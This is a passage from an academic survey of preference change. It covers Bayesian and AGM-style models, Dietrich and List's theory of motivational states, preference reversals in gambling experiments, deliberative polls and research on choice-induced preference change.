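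*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) reports another of Bradley's results, that generalised conditioning can lead from any state of mind to any other if we choose a suitable partition. If the lecturer had also taken an unexplained dislike to her colleague, we could divide the possibilities more finely and enter that dislike as a further input. So the rule constrains her only after someone has specified which propositions the experience affected directly. An advantage of this freedom is that generalised conditioning can be reversed as long as no cell's probability has fallen to zero, so a lecturer whose enthusiasm for decision theory came back could return to her original attitudes. Classical conditioning cannot restore a possibility that it has ruled out, which was part of Dietrich and List's objection to explaining every change of taste by new information.

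In classical conditioning, an agent who learns A needs only her old credences to work out her new ones. Bradley's equations for generalised conditioning do not explain why the desirability of decision theory should fall to −4 and not to 1, which seems to be the most important part. Jeffrey's rule for beliefs has the same gap, since it does not determine how far an overheard remark should raise the lecturer's confidence. Bradley intends the parallel. He treats a change of preference as making up one's mind, and not as the mechanical output of fixed desires plus information. A Humean can still point out that the lecturer could record how often her impressions of overheard remarks turned out to be right, whereas it is much less clear what record would show that −4 was the right value for a course.

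### Hansson's logic of preference change

Hansson's 1995 logic deals with small changes in preference, such as when a person changes her mind about two dishes on a menu. People seldom assign numbers to all the other dishes before making such a change. Hansson adapted his logic from the AGM theory of belief change, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In the AGM theory, a person's beliefs are a set of sentences that she accepts, without degrees. When she accepts a new sentence that conflicts with the others, she gives up only as many of them as she must to restore consistency. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this principle of minimal change as one of the theory's central ideas.

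Hansson applied the same method to sentences about preference, such as "crime novels are at least as good as fantasy". Strohmaier and Messerli describe his four operations. In a *revision*, the agent acquires a preference. In a *contraction*, she loses one, as when a reader who used to rank crime above fantasy no longer has a view. In an *addition*, a new alternative enters her ranking, and in a *subtraction*, an alternative is removed from it.

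An agent may also be undecided. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone who knows that she prefers either *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings* to *Death on the Nile*, but can't remember which. Hansson represents her with two rankings, one for each possibility, and counts her as having a preference only if it appears in both. Bradley later used a similar device, describing a person with unsettled desires as a group of "avatars", each with its own credences and desirabilities. If one avatar values a biology course at 10 and a sociology course at 5, while another reverses these values, the person settles on biology by losing the second avatar.

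Revising one preference can force a person to revise others. Grüne-Yanoff's example is a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi restaurant to a Chinese one. Her preferences are transitive, so she also prefers Afghan to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She cannot keep both of her other preferences, because together they imply that she prefers Afghan to Chinese. Leaving ties aside, she can restore transitivity in three ways.

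| New ranking, best first | Afghan over Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese | Pairs reversed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Reversed | Kept | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Kept | Reversed | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Reversed | Reversed | 3 |

Hansson's rule is to choose the new ranking that differs least from the old one. This excludes reversing the whole ranking, but the other two rankings tie, as in the mustard example. To break such ties, Hansson adds a priority index, which lists the alternatives that the experience has made more open to re-ranking. Preferences about these change first. If the diner's visit put her off Afghan food, the Afghan restaurant goes on the list and falls to the bottom of the ranking, while the other two keep their order. If the Chinese menu delighted her, the Chinese restaurant goes on the list and rises to the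 top. Similarly, Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that someone who rereads *The Lord of the Rings* and decides it is better than *Dune* may open her preferences about fantasy and science fiction to revision, but not those about travel guides.

*An axiomatic approach to revising preferences* (2022) treats the choice between two equally small repairs to a ranking as a sign of how strong the original preferences were. If a diner puts Chinese first and keeps Afghan above Bangladeshi, she has given up her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, so she probably held it less strongly than her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi. Bradley's desirabilities would have included this information from the start.

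### Reasons for changing as little as possible

Bradley's equations do not help the diner choose among the three rankings. To use them, she must first supply new desirabilities for the cells of a partition. Here the cells are the three restaurants, so supplying their desirabilities already ranks them and leaves nothing to calculate. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the model lacks a principle of conservatism. According to this principle, someone who prefers A to B is justified in continuing to do so as long as the preference is consistent with her others and she has no equally good or better reason to drop it.

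He defends the principle partly on the grounds that revising preferences takes effort. It is hard to work out what consistency requires, and harder to carry it out, since a person who has resolved to give up a craving may go on feeling it for a long time. Existing preferences are also valuable because they preserve the results of past reasoning that the person may have forgotten. Finally, he argues that people need some stability in their preferences to make long-term plans, and perhaps to keep their identity. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that these arguments are easiest to make if preferences are real mental states. An economist who uses the word only to summarise choices will find it hard to explain why changing a preference should take effort.

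These are good reasons for some caution, but they do not clearly favour reversing the fewest pairs. One craving may be harder to shed than a dozen idle opinions about restaurants. Someone who has forgotten the reasons for a preference may be holding on to an old mistake. A person with long-term plans needs to keep the preferences those plans depend on, however many others she gives up.

Grüne-Yanoff considers whether Bradley's model could adopt conservatism by measuring the distance between old and new desirabilities. One could count the alternatives whose desirability changes, or add up the sizes of the changes. In the example of the three restaurants, the second method treats a complete reversal as no larger a change than the other two rankings. The methods can also disagree. Suppose an agent who ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D comes to prefer C to A. If she moves A to the bottom, the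 change is minimal by the first method, because only one desirability has changed. If she swaps A and C, the change is minimal by the second. Both revisions reverse three pairs, though reversing two would have been enough. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that the number of reversed pairs is the best guide to how demanding a revision is, and that Hansson's approach is better in these cases.

Hansson's approach can also represent a person who has never compared some of the options, if we drop the requirement of transitivity. Suppose the diner starts with the same two preferences, Afghan over Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi over Chinese, but has never compared Afghan with Chinese. She comes to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. Each new preference replaces its opposite. If she had preferred Afghan to Chinese from the beginning, the second change would have forced her to give up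 either that preference or her new one for Chinese over Bangladeshi. Bradley's model cannot distinguish these two diners, because any numbers that put Afghan above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese also put Afghan above Chinese.

Counting reversed pairs can also overlook a reason for reversing a particular pair. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. A diner who comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan may then have a reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi as well. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this favours the complete reversal, but the ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi would also respect that reason, and it reverses only two pairs. Hansson's rule permits that ranking but equally permits her to leave Bangladeshi on top. Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's logic cannot easily express the condition that if one preference changes, another must change with it. Bradley's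 model can express it if the diner has come to dislike the chef's cooking. When she lowers the desirability of eating this chef's food, the equations lower both restaurants by the same amount, so Chinese can overtake them both while Afghan stays above Bangladeshi. Grüne-Yanoff also grants that Hansson's logic has trouble with preferences that depend on beliefs about means and ends, which Bradley's equations handle best. He aims to persuade Bayesians to borrow from Hansson, but the chef example suggests that Hansson's approach could usefully borrow from theirs too.

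### Combining the two approaches

Two papers from 2025 combine conditioning and AGM revision in a framework where an agent's state of mind consists of judgements about which uncertain rewards are desirable. When she observes an event, she becomes indifferent between rewards that differ only in what they would have paid if the event had not happened. For example, before phoning her hosts, the dinner guest would want a free ticket that pays £10 if they serve meat. Once she knows they are serving fish, the ticket is worth nothing to her. If she merely added this indifference to her old judgements, she would contradict herself. In *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025), she avoids the contradiction by revising her judgements, including the background assumption that such a ticket is always worth having.

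Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, introduce a new conditioning rule based on the same idea and ask which of the AGM axioms it satisfies. The rule satisfies all of them in two special cases, classical propositional logic and full conditional probabilities. This links the two traditions, but only for changes that begin with an observed event. The work does not address the guest's taste in wine, so it extends the theory of derived preferences but not that of fundamental ones.

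*From Doyle to AGM* also collects objections to the AGM theory of belief that apply to preferences as well. The theory requires an agent to accept any new input, even when it contradicts deeply held beliefs. Hansson's revision likewise always adopts the new preference. After one excellent Chinese meal, a diner who has always preferred Afghan food must rearrange her other preferences around the new one, though she might do better to wait for a second meal. The new belief also loses its special status once the agent has accepted it, and the original AGM axioms do not constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones. A diner could therefore switch back and forth between two rankings every evening, making the smallest possible change each time.

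### What sets a change off

The diner's nightly switching would violate the stability assumption, but Hansson's rule of smallest change and Bradley's equations would both allow it. Both approaches start from a change that has already happened, such as the lecturer's boredom or the diner's new liking for Chinese food, and work out what else has to change with it. They do not explain what caused the first change or predict when the next one will come. Grüne-Yanoff's arguments for conservatism are also limited, because they give reasons to avoid unnecessary changes but do not estimate how often changes are necessary.

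Some logicians include the cause of a preference change in the model. *For Better or for Worse* (van Benthem, 2008) describes a logic with an operation called a "suggestion". If someone suggests beer rather than wine and the drinker accepts, the operation deletes every judgement that an outcome with wine is at least as good as one with beer. A drinker who was indifferent then prefers beer, while one who strictly preferred wine no longer ranks the two. The model includes the suggestion but not the drinker's willingness to accept it, and van Benthem notes that the name is only an informal label.

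Consistency can sometimes lead someone to form a new preference. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a reader, Logan, who realises that he prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe. He has never compared Melville with Goethe, but noticing these two preferences may lead him to prefer Melville, even though he has read nothing new and learned nothing more about the three writers.

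## How reasoning changes preferences

Logan's preference for Melville over Goethe followed from his other preferences in one logical step. People usually reason about what they want in a less orderly way. One example from research on automated decision-making is Aethelred, who sees a financial planner about his retirement. He is restless at work, uneasy about his health and more timid about financial risk than he used to be. He turns these feelings into one definite goal, to retire at 60.

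The planner describes several ways to retire at 60, and Aethelred dislikes them all. When the planner asks why he wants to retire at that age, he can't find a good reason. He picked the number arbitrarily, and he has much stronger reasons to keep his salary and benefits. The planner adds that a large proportion of people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. By the end of the meeting, Aethelred has put off the idea for at least five years and plans to try harder to like the job he has. His preferences have changed, although the planner didn't brainwash or force him.

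### What Aethelred learned and what he came to want

Some of this is ordinary learning. If Aethelred wanted to retire early because he expected it to cure his restlessness, and he now thinks it probably won't, his derived preference weakens just as the university applicant's did when she heard about the smaller intake. The planner's scenarios also gave him a better idea of what retiring at 60 would be like.

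It is harder to say what happened when Aethelred looked for a reason to choose 60 and found none, since he received no news about the world. In *Revising incomplete attitudes*, Bradley notes that Bayesian models typically assume that agents have an opinion about everything and are logically omniscient, meaning they have already drawn every consequence of what they believe. Such agents can revise their opinions but never have to form new ones where they had none. Aethelred may have had no settled view about what five more years of salary were worth to him until someone made him think about it.

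We could find out whether his fundamental preferences changed by asking him, before and after the meeting, to compare two fully described lives. In the first, he retires at 60 on a modest income and is content. In the second, he works until 65, is equally content, and retires on a larger income. News about other early retirees should not affect his answer, because the descriptions already specify how content he would be. If he chose the first life before the meeting and the second after it, he would have changed what he wants. If he chose the second both times, his goal of retiring at 60 never fitted his own preferences. If he had an answer only after the meeting, he formed a preference there rather than changing one.

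People also have to form preferences in unfamiliar places. Someone who has just moved to a new town must decide where to shop and which brands to buy, but her old preferences were for shops and brands that the town may not have. Her wish to lead a good life is too vague to help her choose a supermarket. But if she generally prefers short drives to low prices, she can form a preference for the nearer shop once she knows the distances and prices.

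The shopper forms new beliefs when she learns about distances and prices, and she derives her preference for the nearer shop from them. But her general preference may not settle how much extra she would pay to save ten minutes. If she has never had to make that trade before, she has to decide now, and she may revise her decision after a few weeks of shopping. Robots would also have to make such decisions unless they worked in very restricted settings, as would anything else that acted on a person's behalf. A robot cleaning under a child's bed, for example, might have to decide what to do with objects its designers never considered.

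### Properties that move an agent

Dietrich and List have a model of preference change that could represent what happened to Aethelred. It starts from the properties of the alternatives. A property is anything an alternative may have or lack, such as being sweet. At any time, only some properties move the agent, and the set of these is her motivational state, M. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of properties against one another. To compare two alternatives *x* and *y*, the agent considers only the properties that currently move her:

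*x* is at least as good as *y* in state M if and only if {properties in M that *x* has} ≥ {properties in M that *y* has}.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or unsweet and healthy or unhealthy. Only sweetness and healthiness can move the agent, so she has four possible motivational states. Her weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { },

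where the last set is empty. This single ranking determines her preferences in every state.

| Properties that move her | Her ranking of the cakes, best first |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and healthiness | Sweet healthy; unsweet healthy; sweet unhealthy; unsweet unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie, above the two unsweet ones |
| Healthiness only | The two healthy cakes tie, above the two unhealthy ones |
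| Neither | All four tie |

Her ranking of the unsweet healthy cake and the sweet unhealthy one depends on which properties move her. When both do, she compares {healthy} with {sweet} and prefers the healthy cake. When only sweetness does, she compares { } with {sweet} and prefers the sweet cake. When only healthiness does, she compares {healthy} with { } and prefers the healthy cake, and when neither does, she is indifferent. Her preference can therefore reverse even though she knew all along which cakes were healthy and the weighing relation never changes.

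The model rests on two axioms. The first is that only the properties in her motivational state can motivate her, so she is indifferent between alternatives that share all of those properties. This is why she ranks the two sweet cakes equally when only sweetness moves her. The second is that her preference between two alternatives stays the same when she starts to be moved by further properties that neither alternative has. If she begins to care about health, for example, she must still rank the two unhealthy cakes as before. Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates her preferences in every state. The proof requires that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the properties they share.

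A stronger second axiom would also keep her preference fixed when *both* alternatives have the new property. Dietrich and List don't adopt it as a general requirement, because properties can interact. Someone who likes sweet cakes might dislike sweetness in a healthy cake once she starts to think of the cake as health food.

Aethelred could fit the model if he arrived thinking mainly about escaping from his job and left also caring about his salary and benefits, which he had known about all along. Dietrich and List give the example of someone who once cared whether food had a rich taste but, after having gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a change can reverse the best choice. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player ranks outcomes by the total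 of the payoffs she cares about. A player who cares only about her own payoff does better by defecting, which gives her 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If she cares about both payoffs, she does better by cooperating, because the totals in those two cases are 4 instead of 3 and 3 instead of 2.

In their other paper, on non-informational preference change, Dietrich and List replace properties with dimensions, such as a candidate's position on economic policy or on religion. If at least three dimensions can matter to the agent, two similar axioms imply that she adds up an alternative's values on the dimensions that currently motivate her. Suppose a voter values two candidates' economic policies at 5 and 3, and their positions on religion at 1 and 4. If only economic policy motivates her, she prefers the first candidate by 5 to 3. If religion starts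 to motivate her too, she prefers the second by 7 to 6, though she knew both candidates' positions from the start.

A politician could bring about this change deliberately, manipulating voters by getting them to see the issues along different dimensions, which William Riker called "heresthetics". A planner who earned a commission on early pensions could have kept Aethelred thinking about his health. The model represents manipulated changes in the same way as changes produced by careful thought. To distinguish them, Dietrich and List compare the properties that actually motivate an agent in a situation with those that ought to motivate her according to a standard the modeller has to supply, such as self-interest or the welfare of everyone affected.

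### Whether the model can fit anything

If an economist can choose the motivational state after seeing what someone did, the model seems able to explain almost any choice. Dietrich and List reply that testing the model requires hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable situations produce them, and how the agent weighs properties. With all three, the model predicts what the agent will choose in each situation.

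Even one such hypothesis can make the model testable. If at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort alternatives into at most 2³ = 8 levels, so someone who strictly ranked nine cakes would refute the hypothesis. If every situation puts her in the same motivational state, her preferences can't vary between situations, as in standard theory. The cake eater's weighing relation rules out some behaviour even without an assumption about her state. The sweet healthy cake is best or tied for best in all four states, so she should never strictly prefer another cake.

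When a prediction fails, a defender of the model can keep it by giving up one of the added hypotheses. Dietrich and List fairly point out that scientists in other fields face the same choice. But the model explains a particular change of preference only if there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, of what moved the agent. Otherwise her motivational state explains the change no better than a shadow price inferred from her purchases. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to find out what makes a property motivate someone, and mention attention, understanding, emotion and awareness as possibilities.

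### A fixed ranking underneath

Since the weighing relation stays fixed, a defender of the stability assumption could call it the agent's real preference and say that only her view of the cakes changes. Dietrich and List develop this interpretation too. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and an Australian flat white is indifferent between them, but once she notices a difference, she may prefer one. On this interpretation, her fundamental preferences are over drinks as she perceives them and never change, and her preferences over the drinks themselves are derived from these. Dietrich and List find this more promising than attributing every change to new information, and think psychologists may have to decide between it and their original interpretation.

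Strohmaier and Messerli argue that the weighing relation is so similar to a preference that it should count as one. The changes in the model are then not fundamental, because the agent's preferences over alternatives rest on a deeper preference over sets of properties. They also doubt that the weighing relation always stays fixed. Their student, Paris, is choosing between medicine, which has a great professor but not much mathematics, and physics, which has a lot of mathematics but no great professor. Suppose her weighing relation is

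{professor} > { } > {mathematics, professor} > {mathematics}.

No motivational state can make Paris prefer physics. Even if only mathematics moves her, she compares { } for medicine with {mathematics} for physics and still prefers medicine. The model could represent her becoming an enthusiastic mathematician only if the weighing relation itself changed, and it has no rule for that. Strohmaier and Messerli know of no principle of rationality that forbids such a change, and they think it would be bold to propose a psychological law against it.

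The model assumes that preferences are stable at the deeper level but provides no evidence for it. Much like Becker's extended utility function, it keeps preferences constant by defining them over something other than ordinary goods. The cake eater's ranking of actual cakes can still change as quickly as her attention does, which may be faster than she acquires new evidence.

### Possibilities that nobody had considered

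In Dietrich and List's model, the set of alternatives is fixed. But thinking or talking to someone can also reveal an alternative the agent had never considered. Conditioning cannot represent this change, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities that already have some. Bradley has proposed a rule for extending attitudes to new possibilities, and *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) explains it with an example about tomorrow's weather.

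Suppose your credence that it will be cold and cloudy is 0.2, and you then consider whether it will also be humid. You divide the 0.2 between cold, cloudy and humid weather and cold, cloudy and dry weather. If you instead think of a possibility that excludes all the others, such as mist, you have to take some credence from each of them. Bradley's rule is to keep their proportions. If you had given cold rain 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and you now give mist 0.2, the old credences shrink to 0.32 and 0.08, so cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow. Bradley applies the rule to desires as well, saying we should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences", so if you preferred rain to snow before you thought of mist, you should still prefer it afterwards.

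Mahtani argues that the rule fails even for beliefs. Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give credence 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, the only tenant you know of. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" therefore each have credence 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the two credences must stay in proportion, they must stay equal, which leaves no credence for the possibility that the other tenant is singing.

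We could relax the rule to require only that Bob and the landlord stay equally likely. You might then give 0.4 to each of them and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable. But Mahtani describes another case with the same structure. You are sure that a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, then realise that some coins of this kind have Stonehenge instead. If you gave 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to the lion and 0.2 to Stonehenge, you would think tails more likely than heads, though you know the coin is fair. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that these cases show we need a theory of how awareness itself changes before we can have any rule for extending beliefs to the new possibilities.

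New possibilities can affect preferences more directly. In a paper also called *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) describe a woman who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She has a delicious soup, asks what is in it and learns about turmeric. She now prefers soup to fish if the soup contains turmeric, and fish to soup if it doesn't. Cadilhac and colleagues regard this as a change in her intrinsic preferences and argue that she could not have had a preference about turmeric until she had the idea of it.

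Bradley's rule can explain part of this change while preserving her old preference. Suppose fish had a desirability of 5 for her and soup had 2. She then distinguishes soup with turmeric, which has a desirability of 8, from soup without it, which has 1. If she thinks that one soup in seven contains turmeric, the average for soup is still 2. If she then learns that her local restaurant puts turmeric in six soups out of seven, soup there has a desirability of 7, so she orders it instead of fish. But the rule doesn't explain why soup with turmeric has a desirability of 8 for her, which she learned by eating it.

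In the model of Cadilhac and colleagues, each preference comes with the conditions it depends on. The woman's preference for coffee over tea does not depend on turmeric, so she keeps it after the discovery. When a new preference contradicts old ones, a person gives up as few of the old ones as possible, starting with those that depend on the most other things. This can leave very little, as it does for the diner who ranked Afghan food above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese, and then came to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Her preferences can be made consistent in two equally small ways, and she keeps only what the two have in common. She still prefers Chinese to Afghan but has no view about where Bangladeshi food belongs.

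The same model can represent someone who settles a conflict between two of her preferences. A smoker wants both to smoke and to live in peace, but she believes that her friends will nag her if she smokes. She decides that peace matters more. She now prefers not to smoke if she can have peace, though she would still rather smoke if she couldn't. Her general preference for smoking has become conditional, although she has acquired no new belief and her preference for peace hasn't changed.

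### When choices and prices disagree

Dietrich and List's model assigns the agent a complete ranking in each motivational state. Experiments on gambling suggest that people may rank the same things in two different ways within a single session. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning £10 and a bet with a 30 per cent chance of winning £30 are both worth £9 on average. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets roughly like these and later priced each bet separately. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the likelier bet.

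The two answers contradict each other. Suppose a student chooses the 90 per cent bet but prices it at £8 and the other at £11. If the bets are worth those prices to her, she should have chosen the other bet, since she presumably prefers £11 to £8. She received no news about either bet that could explain the difference, because the experimenters had told her the odds and prizes from the start.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. If they don't adjust far enough, they overprice bets with big prizes. In later eye-tracking research, people looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding. In the terms of Dietrich and List's model, the form of the question may affect which properties of a bet motivate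 a person.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the effect was not limited to students, who might answer carelessly when little is at stake. The economists Grether and Plott then ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), considered possible faults in the earlier work, including the lack of real incentives. When subjects chose the bet they were more likely to win, they priced the other bet higher 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent of the time with them.

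Real stakes did not make people consistent, and Collins and James (2015) conclude that reversals persisted through all the variations that Grether and Plott tried. But the percentages do not prove that money makes reversals more common, because they include only cases in which the subject chose the likelier bet, and paying people can change how often that happens.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

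Many psychologists conclude from such results that people often have no stored ranking of options and instead construct a preference when asked, by a method that depends on the question. Plott later proposed the rival "discovered preference" hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but respond impulsively to unfamiliar tasks at first. On this view, practice, feedback and real incentives help them find out what they prefer, and their choices become consistent.

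If Plott is right, reversals should become rarer as people gain experience. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether tested this by having people price bets repeatedly under two procedures. One was a second-price auction, in which the winner's price depends on a rival's bid, so bidders do best to bid what a bet is worth to them. The other was an individual task in which a person names the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, the experimenter draws an offer at random, and she sells at that offer if it is at least as high as her price. The two procedures gave similar results in the first round, but by the fifth their results differed, and the auction market had reduced reversals.

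The auction result favours Plott, but repetition alone cannot explain it, because people repeated the individual task too. Collins and James point out that people in the market were also no longer deciding alone. People who see market prices may copy them, which could make their own prices consistent without anyone having discovered a preference. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could start several groups of similar people at different market prices. The groups should end up with similar valuations if people are discovering preferences they already had, but should stay close to their starting prices if people are copying.

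Cox and Grether also found fewer reversals when people valued bets through choices than when they named prices, both in markets and individually. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for a person's preferences to vary by chance from one occasion to the next. They found that people were quite regular within choice tasks and within valuation tasks, but seemed to think very differently in the two. Reversals are therefore unlikely to be just random mistakes, which practice might reduce.

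Kim (2012) takes a third position that combines the two views. *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* argues that people have stable background attitudes but construct the beliefs, desires and preferences they use in a particular decision. What they construct depends on the goal they adopt and on what they therefore treat as relevant. Aethelred might weigh his options differently if his goal were to retire at 60 than if it were to enjoy the next five years, even though his background attitudes stayed the same. Kim applies this to beliefs as much as to preferences, so it does not show that preferences are less stable than beliefs.

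Plott's hypothesis is more plausible for decisions that people make repeatedly. The newcomer to the strange town shops every week, and after a few months she may well know which shop she prefers. But most people retire only once, so Aethelred has no chance to practise. If he constructed his answer during the meeting, and would construct a different one a year later, we could not infer that a preference he had held all year had changed.

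### What happens when people deliberate together

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, people think at length about an unfamiliar question, usually without the practice that Plott's hypothesis requires. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups with moderators and put questions to experts and politicians. Then they answer the same survey again.

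Some preferences change a lot after discussion. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered US voters for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. A control group answered the same questions before and after the event but did not attend. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to come legally fell from about four in five to about two in five. Among Democratic participants, support for government-funded savings bonds for newborn children fell from about three in five to about one in five. Participants' views on policy became much less polarised.

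The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the event changed people's opinions, but it does not show which part of the event was responsible, because participants received information, heard arguments and met people from the other party all in the same weekend. Fishkin has argued that information causes much of the change, since in deliberative polls those who learn the most tend to change their opinions the most. If so, many of these are changes in derived preferences. A voter who learns that a policy would cost more than she thought may stop supporting it without wanting anything different for her country. But people who learn a lot may also listen more carefully to others and think harder about what matters to them, so their fundamental preferences may have changed too.

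Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for a change in how participants organised the alternatives. They measured how close participants' rankings of policy options in several deliberative polls came to being "single-peaked". Suppose a town is choosing between no new power plant, a small one and a large one. A resident's ranking is single-peaked on the scale from none to large if she likes options less the further they are from her favourite. Someone who ranks no plant first, a large plant second and a small plant last does not fit this scale, and must be thinking about the question in some other way.

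After deliberation, more participants had rankings that fitted a common scale. The increase was greater on issues that had received less public attention beforehand, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, judging by their knowledge of the issue. But participants generally did not come to agree on which option was best. Dietrich and List cite this work as an example of preference change through deliberation, and their model offers a natural explanation. If discussion led people to focus on the same dimension but they still favored different positions on it, their rankings would become more similar in structure without converging on one answer. New information could have the same effect, for instance if people learned that a small plant would bring most of the benefits of a large one with less pollution. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to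 ask participants which considerations moved them, as well as what they knew and which policy they preferred.

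## How choosing and experience change preferences

Deliberation usually ends in a choice, and a person's preferences may keep changing after that choice. Someone who takes a job in one city over one in another may come to like the city she picked because she picked it. She may lose interest in the other city because she can no longer move there. Or she may live in her new city for ten years and end up wanting a different kind of life. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on the effect of choosing. The case that people adjust their preferences to what is available, and that experience changes those preferences, rests more on examples and surveys.

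### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm published the original experiment in 1956. Women students rated eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio, chose between two of them to take home, and then rated all eight again. On average, they rated the product they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Psychologists call this "spreading".

The usual explanation comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. A person who chose the toaster over the radio feels uncomfortable when she thinks of the radio's attractions and the toaster's faults. She relieves the discomfort by liking the toaster more and the radio less. If this is right, her preferences have changed even though she has learned nothing new about either product.

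More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings could spread in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. This can happen whenever people rate things imprecisely and their choices partly reflect what they like.

Suppose 100 people each give two posters a rating of 5. The ratings are rough. In fact, half of these people like poster A at 6 and poster B at 4, and the other half like them the other way round. When they choose, 80 of them pick the poster they really like better and 20 slip up. If they then rate the posters accurately, the 80 put the chosen poster 2 points above the rejected one, and the 20 put it 2 points below. The average spread is

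0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points,

though nobody likes either poster any more or less than before.

Brehm's control group, whose members received a product without choosing it, does not solve the problem. Researchers usually leave out the roughly one quarter of choosers who picked the item they had rated lower. They can't leave out the matching quarter of the control group, because nobody knows what those people would have chosen.

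The same mistake can occur without any ratings. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker, B, and a third one, C. Only 37 per cent chose B. The researchers assumed that children whose preferences had not changed would choose B 50 per cent of the time, so they concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. Chen and Risen instead counted the possible rankings. Three of the six ways to rank the stickers put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only one of those, ABC, puts B above C. Children with fixed preferences would therefore choose B about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37 per cent.

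Chen and Risen then asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, but their prints had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, which the choice cannot have caused. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 among those who chose after it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

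Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences always produce positive spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that this is false in general, though it holds when the two items' first ratings are equal, as in the poster example. When the first ratings are unequal, part of the gap is probably luck, so the gap tends to shrink in the second ratings, and the measured spread can be negative. They think the older experiments are still informative because those experiments found positive spreading so consistently. But they agree that Brehm's design is flawed, since a sound test would show no average change in people whose preferences are fixed.

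### How large the effect is

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran Brehm's experiment 10,000 times on simulated people with fixed preferences. The simulated people's ratings of the chosen and rejected items moved apart after hard choices between equally rated items, but hardly at all after easy ones. Psychologists had been counting this pattern as support for dissonance theory because the theory predicts it.

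Izuma and Murayama also combined four experiments with adequate controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of experiments in the traditional style had found an average of 0.61. In one of the four, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations that would appear too briefly to read, but showed them nonsense strings of letters instead. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here, because these choices could not reveal people's preferences.

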